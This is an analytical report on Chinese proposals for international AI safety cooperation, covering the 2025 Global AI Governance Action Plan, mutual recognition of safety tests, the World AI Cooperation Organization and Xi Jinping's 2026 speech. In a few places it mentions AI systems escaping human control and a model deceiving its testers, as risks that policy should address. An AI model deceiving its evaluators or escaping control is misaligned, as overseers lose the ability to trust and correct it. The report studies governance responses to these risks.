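# Chinese Proposals for International Cooperation on AI Safety Research

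## Who writes China's proposals and what they mean by AI safety

Since 2023, Chinese ministries, research institutes and independent experts have published a series of proposals for international cooperation on the safety of artificial intelligence. They describe dangers that cross borders, such as terrorists using AI or AI systems escaping human control, and suggest how governments, companies and scientists might address them together. The proposals vary widely in scale. The largest, the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), is on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and covers subjects ranging from data centres and farming to emergency response. One of the smallest, in Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), is that agencies in China and the United States should designate emergency contact points for AI.

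Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published that idea on 3 September 2026. Within the month the two governments had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two presidents had already decided in May to open talks, so we can't assume the article led to the agreement. But a scholar's suggestion can read much like a government's commitment, so foreign readers need to know who wrote each one.

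### The authors, by distance from the state

Only the government can commit China to anything, but several ministries publish on AI, so what China proposes depends somewhat on which ministry writes it. The Foreign Ministry states the general line. In September 2026 its spokesperson called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI and welcomed talks with Washington, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, and other departments issued a plan for AI cooperation, which the Shanghai Municipal Government summarised in *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a separate plan on AI ethics, released the same day and prepared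 under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety bodies of other countries. Its leaders say it has state support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found the claim credible but could not determine its exact relationship with the state. The association can speak for a group of well-connected experts and gives foreigners a point of contact, but it cannot promise that a ministry will act.

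Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) under Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. CISS scholars sign their own articles and speak for themselves, within the limits of working at a Chinese university. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) cites research on the Communist Party's extensive control over university administration, staffing and research priorities. Scholars still have some room to criticize the government. Xiao, for example, complains in the same article that Beijing has yet to set out a clear agenda for its talks with Washington.

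Shanghai AI Laboratory gets most or all of its funding from public sources, which ties it more closely to the state, but it is further from diplomacy. Its main job is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. It has also built safety tests, including SALAD-Bench, a set of questions for checking whether a model will produce toxic content or help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The laboratory can speak with authority about what its researchers have measured, but it has no mandate to set policy.

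Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing, has the least claim to speak for the government. It convenes discussions on AI safety and explains the Chinese debate to foreigners. Brian Tse of Concordia told the Carnegie Council that the field is richer and more diverse than many people abroad realise. Concordia also works with official bodies, and in 2024 it joined a think tank under the industry ministry in collecting examples of good practice in managing the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia cautions that the expert opinions it translates are not government policy, though they help shape the domestic debate. The same is true of Concordia's own proposals.

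These authors know each other well, so when several of them ask for the same thing, it is weaker evidence of a Chinese consensus than if they were unconnected. Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory both belong to CnAISDA, and Fu Ying introduced the association in Paris. In July 2026, CISS co-hosted a closed-door meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure that CnAISDA had organised, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026).

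### One word for safety and security

These writers all discuss *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. In English, safety is protection from any harm, including unintended harm, as in aviation safety, while security usually implies an opponent, as in airport security. The Center for AI Policy draws roughly this distinction in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) and notes that Chinese does not make it. *Anquan* appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, as DigiChina points out in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), and also in the ordinary phrase for AI safety.

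Official English translations of Chinese AI policy render the word *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". In a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology, China (2025) printed its main AI governance texts in Chinese and English. In the English versions, the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 aims to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the Action Plan of July 2025 aims to ensure AI's "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". The four Chinese terms are the same in both texts, so the change in English wording is not evidence that Beijing turned its attention from attackers to accidents. Even within the Action Plan, *anquan* is translated as "security" in the point on technical standards and "safety" two points later.

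The bigger difficulty is what the word covers. Party statements often say that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Elmgren and Guest cite Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, on what this phrase means. He found that officials who used it have historically been concerned mostly with national security and sovereign control over the technology, and said much less about whether the systems themselves were technically safe. The 2023 Initiative uses the same list and adds fairness.

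Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025) goes further and concludes that "safety and security", in the English version of a much-praised AI safety pledge, probably means political security first. Seventeen Chinese companies signed the pledge in December 2024, and ten of them contributed to the standards for testing generative AI that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

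His evidence is good on what a chatbot must do to reach the Chinese market but weaker on what Chinese officials want from other countries, where their concerns clearly include those of Western researchers. In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for AI to always remain under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him directly, though the memo collects encouraging statements and so cannot show how typical they are.

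The harms an author lists are probably the best guide to what that author means by "AI safety". When Elmgren and Guest looked at the testing platform of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another member of CnAISDA, in 2024, its "safety and values" category included both help with cyberattacks and content that "maliciously slanders the CCP". A foreign laboratory could readily compare results on cyberattacks, but two countries that promised only to share "safety tests" would still have to decide which tests they meant.

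### Summits, institutes and back channels

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 build on two documents from the autumn of 2023. On 20 October the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called on countries to exchange information, test AI according to its level of risk and keep it under human control. It also said that every country has an equal right to develop AI, objected to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", and supported discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. Less than two weeks later, a Chinese delegation led by a vice minister of science and technology attended the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic,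 harm, and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research.

Britain and the United States used the same summit to announce the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, study how to make them safer, help to write standards and work with their counterparts abroad. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by February 2025, but these differed in structure and focus. Canada, France and India spread the work over existing institutions, and some institutes focused more on privacy or bias than on catastrophes. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name that February, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

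China was not among the ten founding members when the international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or Beijing had failed to set up an institute in time. CnAISDA appeared three months later. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models itself, as its foreign counterparts do, and judged that its main purpose was to represent China abroad.

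Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks are between scholars, former officials and scientists, who can speak more freely because what they say does not bind their governments. CISS has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The dialogue reached its tenth round in 2024, and CISS researchers drew on earlier sessions for a 2026 collection on AI in China and the United States. Track 1 talks have been much less regular. After an official meeting on AI in May 2024, the two governments held no others for more than two years. In September 2026, China and the United States discussed AI within their trade consultations, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the discussion, as *Global Times* reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to hold another round in November.

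Xiao argues that experts have already worked through many of the technical questions in unofficial (Track 2) meetings and that the main obstacles are political. If so, more of these meetings will not achieve much without officials willing to take up the results. Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks while governments hold the power to act on it. This gap is a reason to hold official and unofficial talks at the same time.

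Talks on either track go better when both sides share a list of dangers. The closest thing to one is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and two Tsinghua scientists served as senior advisers. Chinese experts therefore helped shape the report, but it makes no recommendations, so their involvement does not commit Beijing to a policy.

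The report sorts risks into three groups according to how the harm comes about:

- **Misuse**, which the report calls malicious use: somebody uses AI to do harm, through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunction:** a system does harm that nobody asked for. This runs from unreliable answers to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.
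- **Systemic risk:** harm follows from the wide use of AI across a society, for instance through lost jobs or people's growing dependence on machines for their decisions.

Xiao proposes these groups of risks as an agenda for the US–China talks, but narrows the first to misuse "by nonstate actors". Bengio and colleagues also discuss state-associated groups that use AI in cyber operations. Two rival governments can discuss terrorists and criminals more easily than their own hackers.

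Much of what Chinese ministries propose does not fit this scheme. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, leaving out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which the Action Plan includes. Chinese officials also regard helping poorer countries build and govern AI as a central part of cooperation, but this does not fit a scheme of risks because it is not a risk.

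A government deciding whether to take up a proposal would therefore need to know more than the type of risk it addresses. It would need to know what subject the proposal covers; who the partners would be (the United States, developing countries, other safety institutes or everyone); which forum they would work through (the United Nations, a summit, an official dialogue or a meeting of scientists); and what they would do (share information, carry out joint research, agree common rules or provide aid).

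## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. It is a little unclear how far the plan binds the government. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that the plan was issued under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government. But the Foreign Ministry put it online the same day, and four days later Fu (2025), China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General in *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* to circulate it as a General Assembly document.

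It is also unclear who else supports the plan. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University describes a joint release by China and "its international partners" in a Xinhua column (Liang (2025), *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*). Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, said that no other governments or organisations had signed on (Hendrix (2025), *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*). The published text has no list of signatories, so it is safest to treat the plan as China's own position.

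### How much of the plan is about safety

One way to measure the plan's emphasis is to assign each of its 13 points to one group, based on the point's heading and the requests that make up most of its text.

| Main purpose | Points | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and using AI | 1 (opportunities), 2 (innovation), 3 (industry), 4 (infrastructure), 5 (open-source ecosystem), 6 (data), 9 (public services), 12 (capacity-building) | 8 |
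| Rules and institutions | 8 (standards), 11 (the UN's Global Digital Compact), 13 (forums for companies, researchers and officials) | 3 |
| Energy and environment | 7 | 1 |
| Safety | 10 | 1 |

By this count, development outweighs safety by eight points to one, but the count slightly understates the attention given to safety. Point 10 is the longest of the 13, at about 160 words in English, and takes up more than a tenth of the text. Other points also contain safety requests. In the Chinese version, published in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), the word *anquan* occurs in eight points. In point 6 it refers only to data security, and in point 11 it is one item in a list of topics for the United Nations to discuss. In the other six (5, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13), it relates to the safety of AI itself. Under point 9, for example, governments should regularly assess the AI systems they use in health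 care, education and transport.

Chinese commentators openly acknowledge the plan's emphasis on development. China Daily (2025) puts "aligning AI with development goals" at the centre of the plan's six principles, although the official text lists it third. In *From innovation to deployment*, Jun Wu of Fudan University reads the plan as favouring the wide use of AI over speculative research (Wu, 2025). Liang counts 20 uses of "global" and 16 of "international", and concludes that all 13 actions are globally coordinated efforts. This overstates the coordination, because much of point 9 is advice to governments about their own public services, which they could follow without consulting other countries.

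### Point 10, request by request

Point 10 packs its safety requests into six sentences. The table sorts them by the kind of action each would need.

| Request | Kind of action | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks promptly and establish a "widely recognized" safety framework | National assessment, leading to common rules | Which risks; who drafts the framework; whose recognition counts |
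| Manage AI by category and tier | National rules that countries could later align | The tiers and the thresholds between them |
| Build a system for testing and evaluating risks | National action or common rules; the wording allows both | Who tests, which models, and what counts as failing |
| Share information and develop emergency response | Common rules, if the sharing is to cross borders | Who reports to whom, how quickly, and what counts as an emergency |
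| Protect personal information and training data | National action | Whose data-protection standards apply |
| Invest more in research and make AI more interpretable, transparent and safe | National funding, with no request for joint research | Sums, recipients and research questions |
| Make AI services traceable, to prevent misuse | National action | Which records to keep, for how long, and who may see them |
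| Set up open platforms for sharing best practice | International exchange of knowledge | Host, members, funding and starting date |

None of these requests comes with a named partner, a budget, a deadline or a numerical threshold.

The English translation makes point 10 sound more collective than the Chinese. Every English sentence begins "We need to", as if a group of countries were making a promise. The Chinese sentences have no subject, which is normal in Chinese policy writing, so the reader has to infer who should act. Elsewhere, the plan explicitly calls for joint work. Point 7 asks countries to write energy and water efficiency standards for AI jointly (联合制定), and point 6 asks them to cooperate on building datasets. By contrast, only the last sentence of point 10 mentions international cooperation, and a government could do most of what the point requests on its own.

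Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers. Scientists in different countries could easily divide up this work, but Point 10 of the plan calls only for more investment and better results.

The Chinese and English versions of the request to share information also differ. The Chinese text calls for mechanisms to share "threat information" (威胁信息), which in cybersecurity usually means details about attackers, their methods and the software flaws they exploit. Read narrowly, the phrase would cover a warning that criminals were using a chatbot to write malicious code, but perhaps not a report that a model had deceived its testers. The English version refers to "AI safety risks and threats", which would cover both. Two governments that wanted to act on the request would first have to agree on what information to share. Concordia summarises the clause as a "global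 framework" for sharing threat information, but neither version uses the word "global" there.

Point 10 also names no specific danger beyond "misuse and abuse", and mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Speakers at the same conference were much more direct. Concordia AI reports that Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated think tank, warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, said that AI in charge of its own training might escape human control. Chinese officials had therefore probably heard of these risks, and the plan may have omitted them because a short text meant for every government in the world was the wrong place to list them.

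### Open source and "non-sensitive" technology

Traceability works reasonably well for a service that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can log who used it and how. It works badly for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. The developer can't see what people do with their copies and can't take the copies back.

Point 5 calls for more openness, including cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation and compatible products. As safeguards, it proposes an "open-source compliance system" and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. It does not specify who would write the guidelines or whether they would cover AI models as well as ordinary software. Webster told Hendrix that he could not quite see how technology would be both open and "controllable". One answer would be to test models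 thoroughly before release, since control is so weak afterwards. The guidelines could require such testing, but point 5 does not.

Point 5 ends with a call for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" (非敏感技术资源). The scope of this call depends largely on the term "non-sensitive", which the plan does not define. Presumably each government would decide for itself what counts as sensitive. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds, while point 2 of the plan asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

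China's own position on open-source models could also change. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports of possible restrictions on access to these models. She could not tell whether the motive was safety or a fear of leaking know-how. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded from Xi's speech that Beijing was not ready to give up open source, which would mean giving up a lot. According to Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, the Chinese company Alibaba had released more than 400 open models in its Qwen series by February 2026, and users had downloaded them over a billion times from a single website.

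The plan's opening lines also differ between the two languages. In English, AI is "an international public good", while in Chinese it "can also be" one (也可以是), a qualification that Sinocism's translation keeps. The Chinese wording is more sensible. AI as a whole is not yet something every country can freely use, because companies keep many of the best models to themselves.

### Standards bodies

Of the plan's requests, point 8 has the clearest existing venues. It supports more dialogue between national standards bodies and names three international ones: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency; the International Organization for Standardization (ISO); and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists existing Chinese committees on AI and cybersecurity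 that mirror joint ISO/IEC committees. These mirror committees prepare China's position for the international meetings.

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, argues that Beijing wants to set future AI standards through the ITU, where states make the decisions and companies and civil society have little or no say (Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*). China's long campaign for state-led internet governance lends his argument some support, but the wording of point 8 lends it less because it puts ISO and IEC alongside the ITU and stresses industry's role in writing standards.

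Point 8 doesn't distinguish between kinds of standards, though some would be much easier to agree on than others. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that might write standards and finds safety thresholds best suited to like-minded governments, because a threshold reflects how much risk a society will accept. For a group that includes both the United States and China, it recommends standards for process and management, such as plans for responding to and recovering from incidents. The two countries could both require companies to have such plans without agreeing on how dangerous a model may be.

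### What mutual recognition would take

The plan's most concrete idea for cooperation on testing is in point 12, on capacity-building (helping poorer countries use and govern AI). "Leading countries in AI" should support developing countries by building infrastructure, running training courses, arranging trade events and compiling datasets. They should also set up joint laboratories and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" (安全测评互认平台). Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the results of another's safety assessment instead of repeating it.

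This could greatly benefit governments that have no testers of their own and companies that want to sell one model in many countries. But the idea appears under aid to developing countries, so it is weak evidence that Beijing wants to exchange test results with Washington. The joint laboratories are vaguer still. Point 12 does not specify what they would study, so they might work on something other than AI safety.

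The plan does not explain how recognition would work. Suppose China and Singapore want to accept each other's tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A Chinese laboratory gives a new model 40 simulated hacking tasks, and the model completes 12. What would the two governments need to agree on before Singapore could rely on that result?

They would need to agree on what to test for, since Chinese safety tests can include political content. They would also have to specify exactly which product was tested. Singapore could learn little about a model without safeguards from a result for the same model with them switched on, and an update a month later might change the score.

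To interpret a result of 12 tasks out of 40, Singapore would also need to know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how hard the testers tried to get past its refusals. With ten attempts at each task instead of one, the same model might complete 20. A shared standard would help. *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026), published by w.media, reported that Singapore proposed one for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, in April 2026. The proposal went to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, for which China already has a mirror committee.

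Singapore would also need a reason to trust the laboratory. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* describes a domestic approach to this problem, a programme to accredit private companies that test AI systems. Two countries could accept each other's accreditation, or each could inspect the other's laboratories and repeat a sample of the tests. They could start by testing something together, as Singapore and Japan did for a joint report announced in MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025).

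The hardest question is what one country must allow on the basis of another's test score. Suppose Singapore demands extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 10 of the tasks, while China sets the limit at 15. A Chinese laboratory reports a score of 12, so its model passes in China. If the two countries recognise only each other's measurements, Singapore accepts the score but applies its own limit and demands the safeguards. If they have agreed to recognise each other's verdicts, Singapore must admit the model even though it breaks Singapore's rule. Recognising measurements is therefore much easier, and it would still spare Singapore from running the test itself. *Looking ahead* (2025), on cooperation between the European Union's AI Office and the British institute, also discusses recognising "risk measurement". It proposes that the two bodies first align how they set and measure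 thresholds.

The governments would then have to decide how much evidence to share along with the score. The full list of hacking tasks could help an attacker, and a developer who saw it could train a model to pass the test. *Looking ahead* suggests that even close partners like the EU and Britain should avoid sharing some information that is proprietary or concerns sensitive risks. It also recommends a common definition of an "incident". China and Singapore would need one too, so that a serious failure in one country could lead the other to suspend recognition.

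Even a well-designed agreement can collapse. *Safer together*, which discusses mutual recognition among AI safety institutes, warns that institutes may rely on one another too heavily, because a political shift or diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation. The developing countries in point 12 would be the most exposed. A country without testers can't check a foreign laboratory's results or replace the laboratory if relations sour. It would be wise to train local testers before opening a recognition platform. Point 12 includes both training and platforms but does not connect them.

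### How analysts received the safety clauses

Analysts in Beijing and abroad responded cautiously to the plan's safety clauses in 2025. Concordia saw strong support in the plan for international measures such as joint testing and emergency protocols, but called the practical impact uncertain. It found no government body publicly responsible for carrying out the plan and no clear mechanism for doing so. Webster found the language "pretty fluffy", with no specific commitments, though he thought the plan focused slightly more on mechanisms than earlier Chinese initiatives on cybersecurity and data.

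Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compared the Chinese plan with the AI plan that the White House had published three days earlier. The American plan named categories of risk, such as biological and nuclear threats and offensive cyber operations, and assigned specific agencies to test for them. The Chinese clauses on risk assessment and tiered management were vague by comparison. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since an American president can give orders to American agencies, while the Chinese plan addresses the whole world. But Beijing could have named the Chinese agencies that would take part. According to the same article, both governments ranked safety below economic gains, though Chinese policy documents were becoming steadily more detailed about safety.

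Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* concluded that neither plan contained a credible way to bridge the two countries' differences. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Mark Scott suggested public health datasets, lessons on upgrading electricity grids and perhaps some "apolitical standards" as common ground, but he did not suggest joint testing of dangerous models.

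Parts of the plan have since moved forward. Both UN bodies that point 11 supported now exist: a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. China's plan had little to do with their creation, since UN members had already agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact. According to LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission's plan of July 2026 includes work on common standards and safety governance, so a named ministry now supports work on some of the same subjects.

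The closest match to point 10 is in Southeast Asia. Yao reports that ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to promote the launch of a China–ASEAN AI Safety Network. It would cover safety assessment, early warning of risks from models, deepfake detection and coordinated emergency responses. Progress on sharing threat information is harder to find. A year after the plan came out, Yao still listed mechanisms for sharing it among the things that China should promote.

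## Capacity-building aid and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Aid to poorer countries has progressed further since 2025 than any of the safety requests in the Global AI Governance Action Plan. It is now supported by a UN resolution, a new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai and a plan from China's economic planning agency. Most of this aid would help countries use AI, though a smaller part could help them test AI systems or respond to failures.

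### The UN resolution of July 2024

China led the UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. China's co-sponsors on the June draft, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), were mostly developing countries, such as Nigeria, Indonesia and Pakistan. Razdan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States, by the day of adoption.

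The United States supported China's resolution partly to return a favour. In March 2024, China had joined at the last minute as a co-sponsor of a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, according to Bloomberg (2024). Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, called the two resolutions complementary. He described the American one as "more general" and China's as focused on capacity-building, Fortune (2024) reported.

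The resolution encourages richer countries to share knowledge, provide funding and help poorer ones build skills and institutions. It also calls for lower technology barriers and an open, non-discriminatory business environment, which would benefit China because it faces American export controls. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the resolution stresses ethics and human rights and does not cover military uses. Its only definite task was for the UN Secretary-General to report on the difficulties of developing countries and recommend remedies.

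The resolution probably drew 140 sponsors partly because it is not binding, so a government could support it without promising any money. Their support is good evidence that countries agree on the goal of wider access to AI, but weak evidence that they agree on who should pay for it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The organisation, usually called WAICO, has its headquarters in Shanghai.

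Besides China, the signatories were 12 Asian and 10 African countries, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). At least six of them, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan, were among the first sponsors of the 2024 resolution. No major Western democracy signed. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum that she would want to see a broader range of countries before believing the effort was gaining traction.

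Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records the ceremonies. The new members bring the total to 37 signatories but do little to meet Schaefer's test.

Signing the WAICO agreement did not bring it into force, although Chinese state media announced WAICO as an existing organisation. The most detailed public account of the agreement is by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. According to Magliveras (2026), WAICO will start work once three states have ratified the agreement, which he still described as a future event on 24 August.

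The very low threshold of three members lets WAICO start quickly, but it could also leave a handful of states making decisions for a nominally global organisation. A Council of all the members makes decisions and needs two-thirds of them present. It tries to reach consensus first, and if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 votes could be enough. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which falls just short of two-thirds. With three members, two would have to attend. Magliveras warns that one vote could then carry a decision, though this would require the other member to abstain.

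#### What WAICO is for

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access, and to address AI's risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. So safety is one of the purposes. It is much harder to find among the functions, which are the things the organisation would actually do. Magliveras lists six:

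- a platform that matches supply and demand among members
- cooperation on capacity-building
- alignment of AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing of best practice
- joint work on AI science and technology, including open-source software and models
- support for global AI governance and for convergence with the UN's work
- cooperation with other international organisations

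This list does not include safety research or model testing, but the heading on aligned technical standards might cover a standard for safety tests, and the one on joint science might cover research on keeping AI under control. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies, so it could presumably create a testing unit without amending the treaty. But a member that wanted one would have to persuade the others, many of which joined for computing power and training. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which rules out work on autonomous weapons.

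#### Who pays

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development. WAICO can earn money from its projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals.

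Company contributions to WAICO create a potential conflict of interest, because an AI developer could help fund an organisation that aligns the technical standards for its products. Under the agreement, the Council must approve each contribution, and the money may not distort WAICO's purposes or functions. The strength of these protections will depend on the financial regulations, which the Council has yet to write. They will matter most if WAICO starts testing models, since a developer should not be paying the people who evaluate its models.

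#### Overlap with the United Nations

WAICO's programme closely resembles one that the UN is trying to start. At the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI governance in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI that would cover skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that more than 20 countries had by then nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. They judge that China intends WAICO to compete with the UN process but that the two programmes would complement each other well, and they recommend that outsiders take part in WAICO's technical work on evaluation standards.

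Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His welcome suggests that the UN leadership did not see WAICO as an open challenge, though a Secretary-General attending the signing in Shanghai could hardly have said otherwise.

The Geneva meeting also drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups put safety first, while governments put capacity-building first. WAICO's order of priorities is therefore close to what many governments were already asking for.

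### The development cooperation plan of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, the day after the signing, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and other departments published their AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. The plan does not mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The subjects match closely, but a Chinese ministry cannot set WAICO's agenda by itself, so for now the plan is a list of what China would like to do.

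The plan has eight areas. The table follows the Chinese text, which Yicai published.

| Area | Main proposals | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Trusted spaces for moving data across borders; shared datasets in many languages | Secure data flows |
| 2. Computing power | Connected facilities; affordable services for developing countries; green energy | None |
| 3. Open source | International communities that share models, algorithms and tools; support for local versions | Jointly written safety guidelines |
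| 4. Applications | Industrial partnerships; AI in medicine, farming, education and government | None, beyond "standardised" use of AI agents |
| 5. Skills | Joint training; occupational standards and certificates; public AI literacy | None |
| 6. Rules and standards | International standards and a mechanism for aligning national ones | None stated |
| 7. Safety governance | Sharing of cyber threat information; joint emergency response; research; best practice | The whole area |
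| 8. AI for good | Common ethical guidelines; action against algorithmic bias; scientific public goods for the Global South | Privacy and "controllable" AI, as ethical principles |

Area 7 repeats much of point 10 of the 2025 plan but narrows a term. The 2025 Chinese text called for sharing "threat information", which could be read narrowly or broadly. The 2026 text calls for sharing "*cybersecurity* threat information" (网络安全威胁信息), which gives governments less reason to report that a model had behaved dangerously by itself.

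The 2026 plan also omits three measures from the 2025 plan: a system for testing and evaluating risks, management of AI by tiers of risk, and platforms for recognising other countries' safety assessments. It doesn't contain the usual Chinese words for testing or evaluation. The NDRC may have left testing to the ministries and regulators that deal with it. Even so, a developing country that asked the NDRC for help with testing could not cite a promise of it in the 2026 plan.

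Research, by contrast, has moved slightly toward joint work. In 2025, the request for more interpretable, transparent and safe AI mostly concerned national investment. It now appears under "collaboration", an area that opens with a call to build safety mechanisms jointly. As in 2025, the text includes no partners, budget or deadline.

The NDRC released ten case studies with the plan, its third annual collection. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) reports that the cases cover a wider range of countries and applications than in earlier years. The collections show that China already provides some form of AI aid, and that the NDRC measures its progress largely by where AI is in use.

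### Xi's speech and the chair's statement

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. Safety was the second of his four main points, after innovation and before respect for different cultures and global governance. According to the official English version (Xi, 2026, *Full text*), he called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and malicious use and to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he also called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control".

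This was Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) specifically in connection with AI, according to Arcesati. In January he had used the idea at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. She also noted his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Inherent risks come from the system itself, such as a flaw in a model's design, while secondary risks follow from its use. The distinction might mean that he worries about models behaving unpredictably. But Arcesati thought it unclear whether China's leaders share foreign researchers' concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

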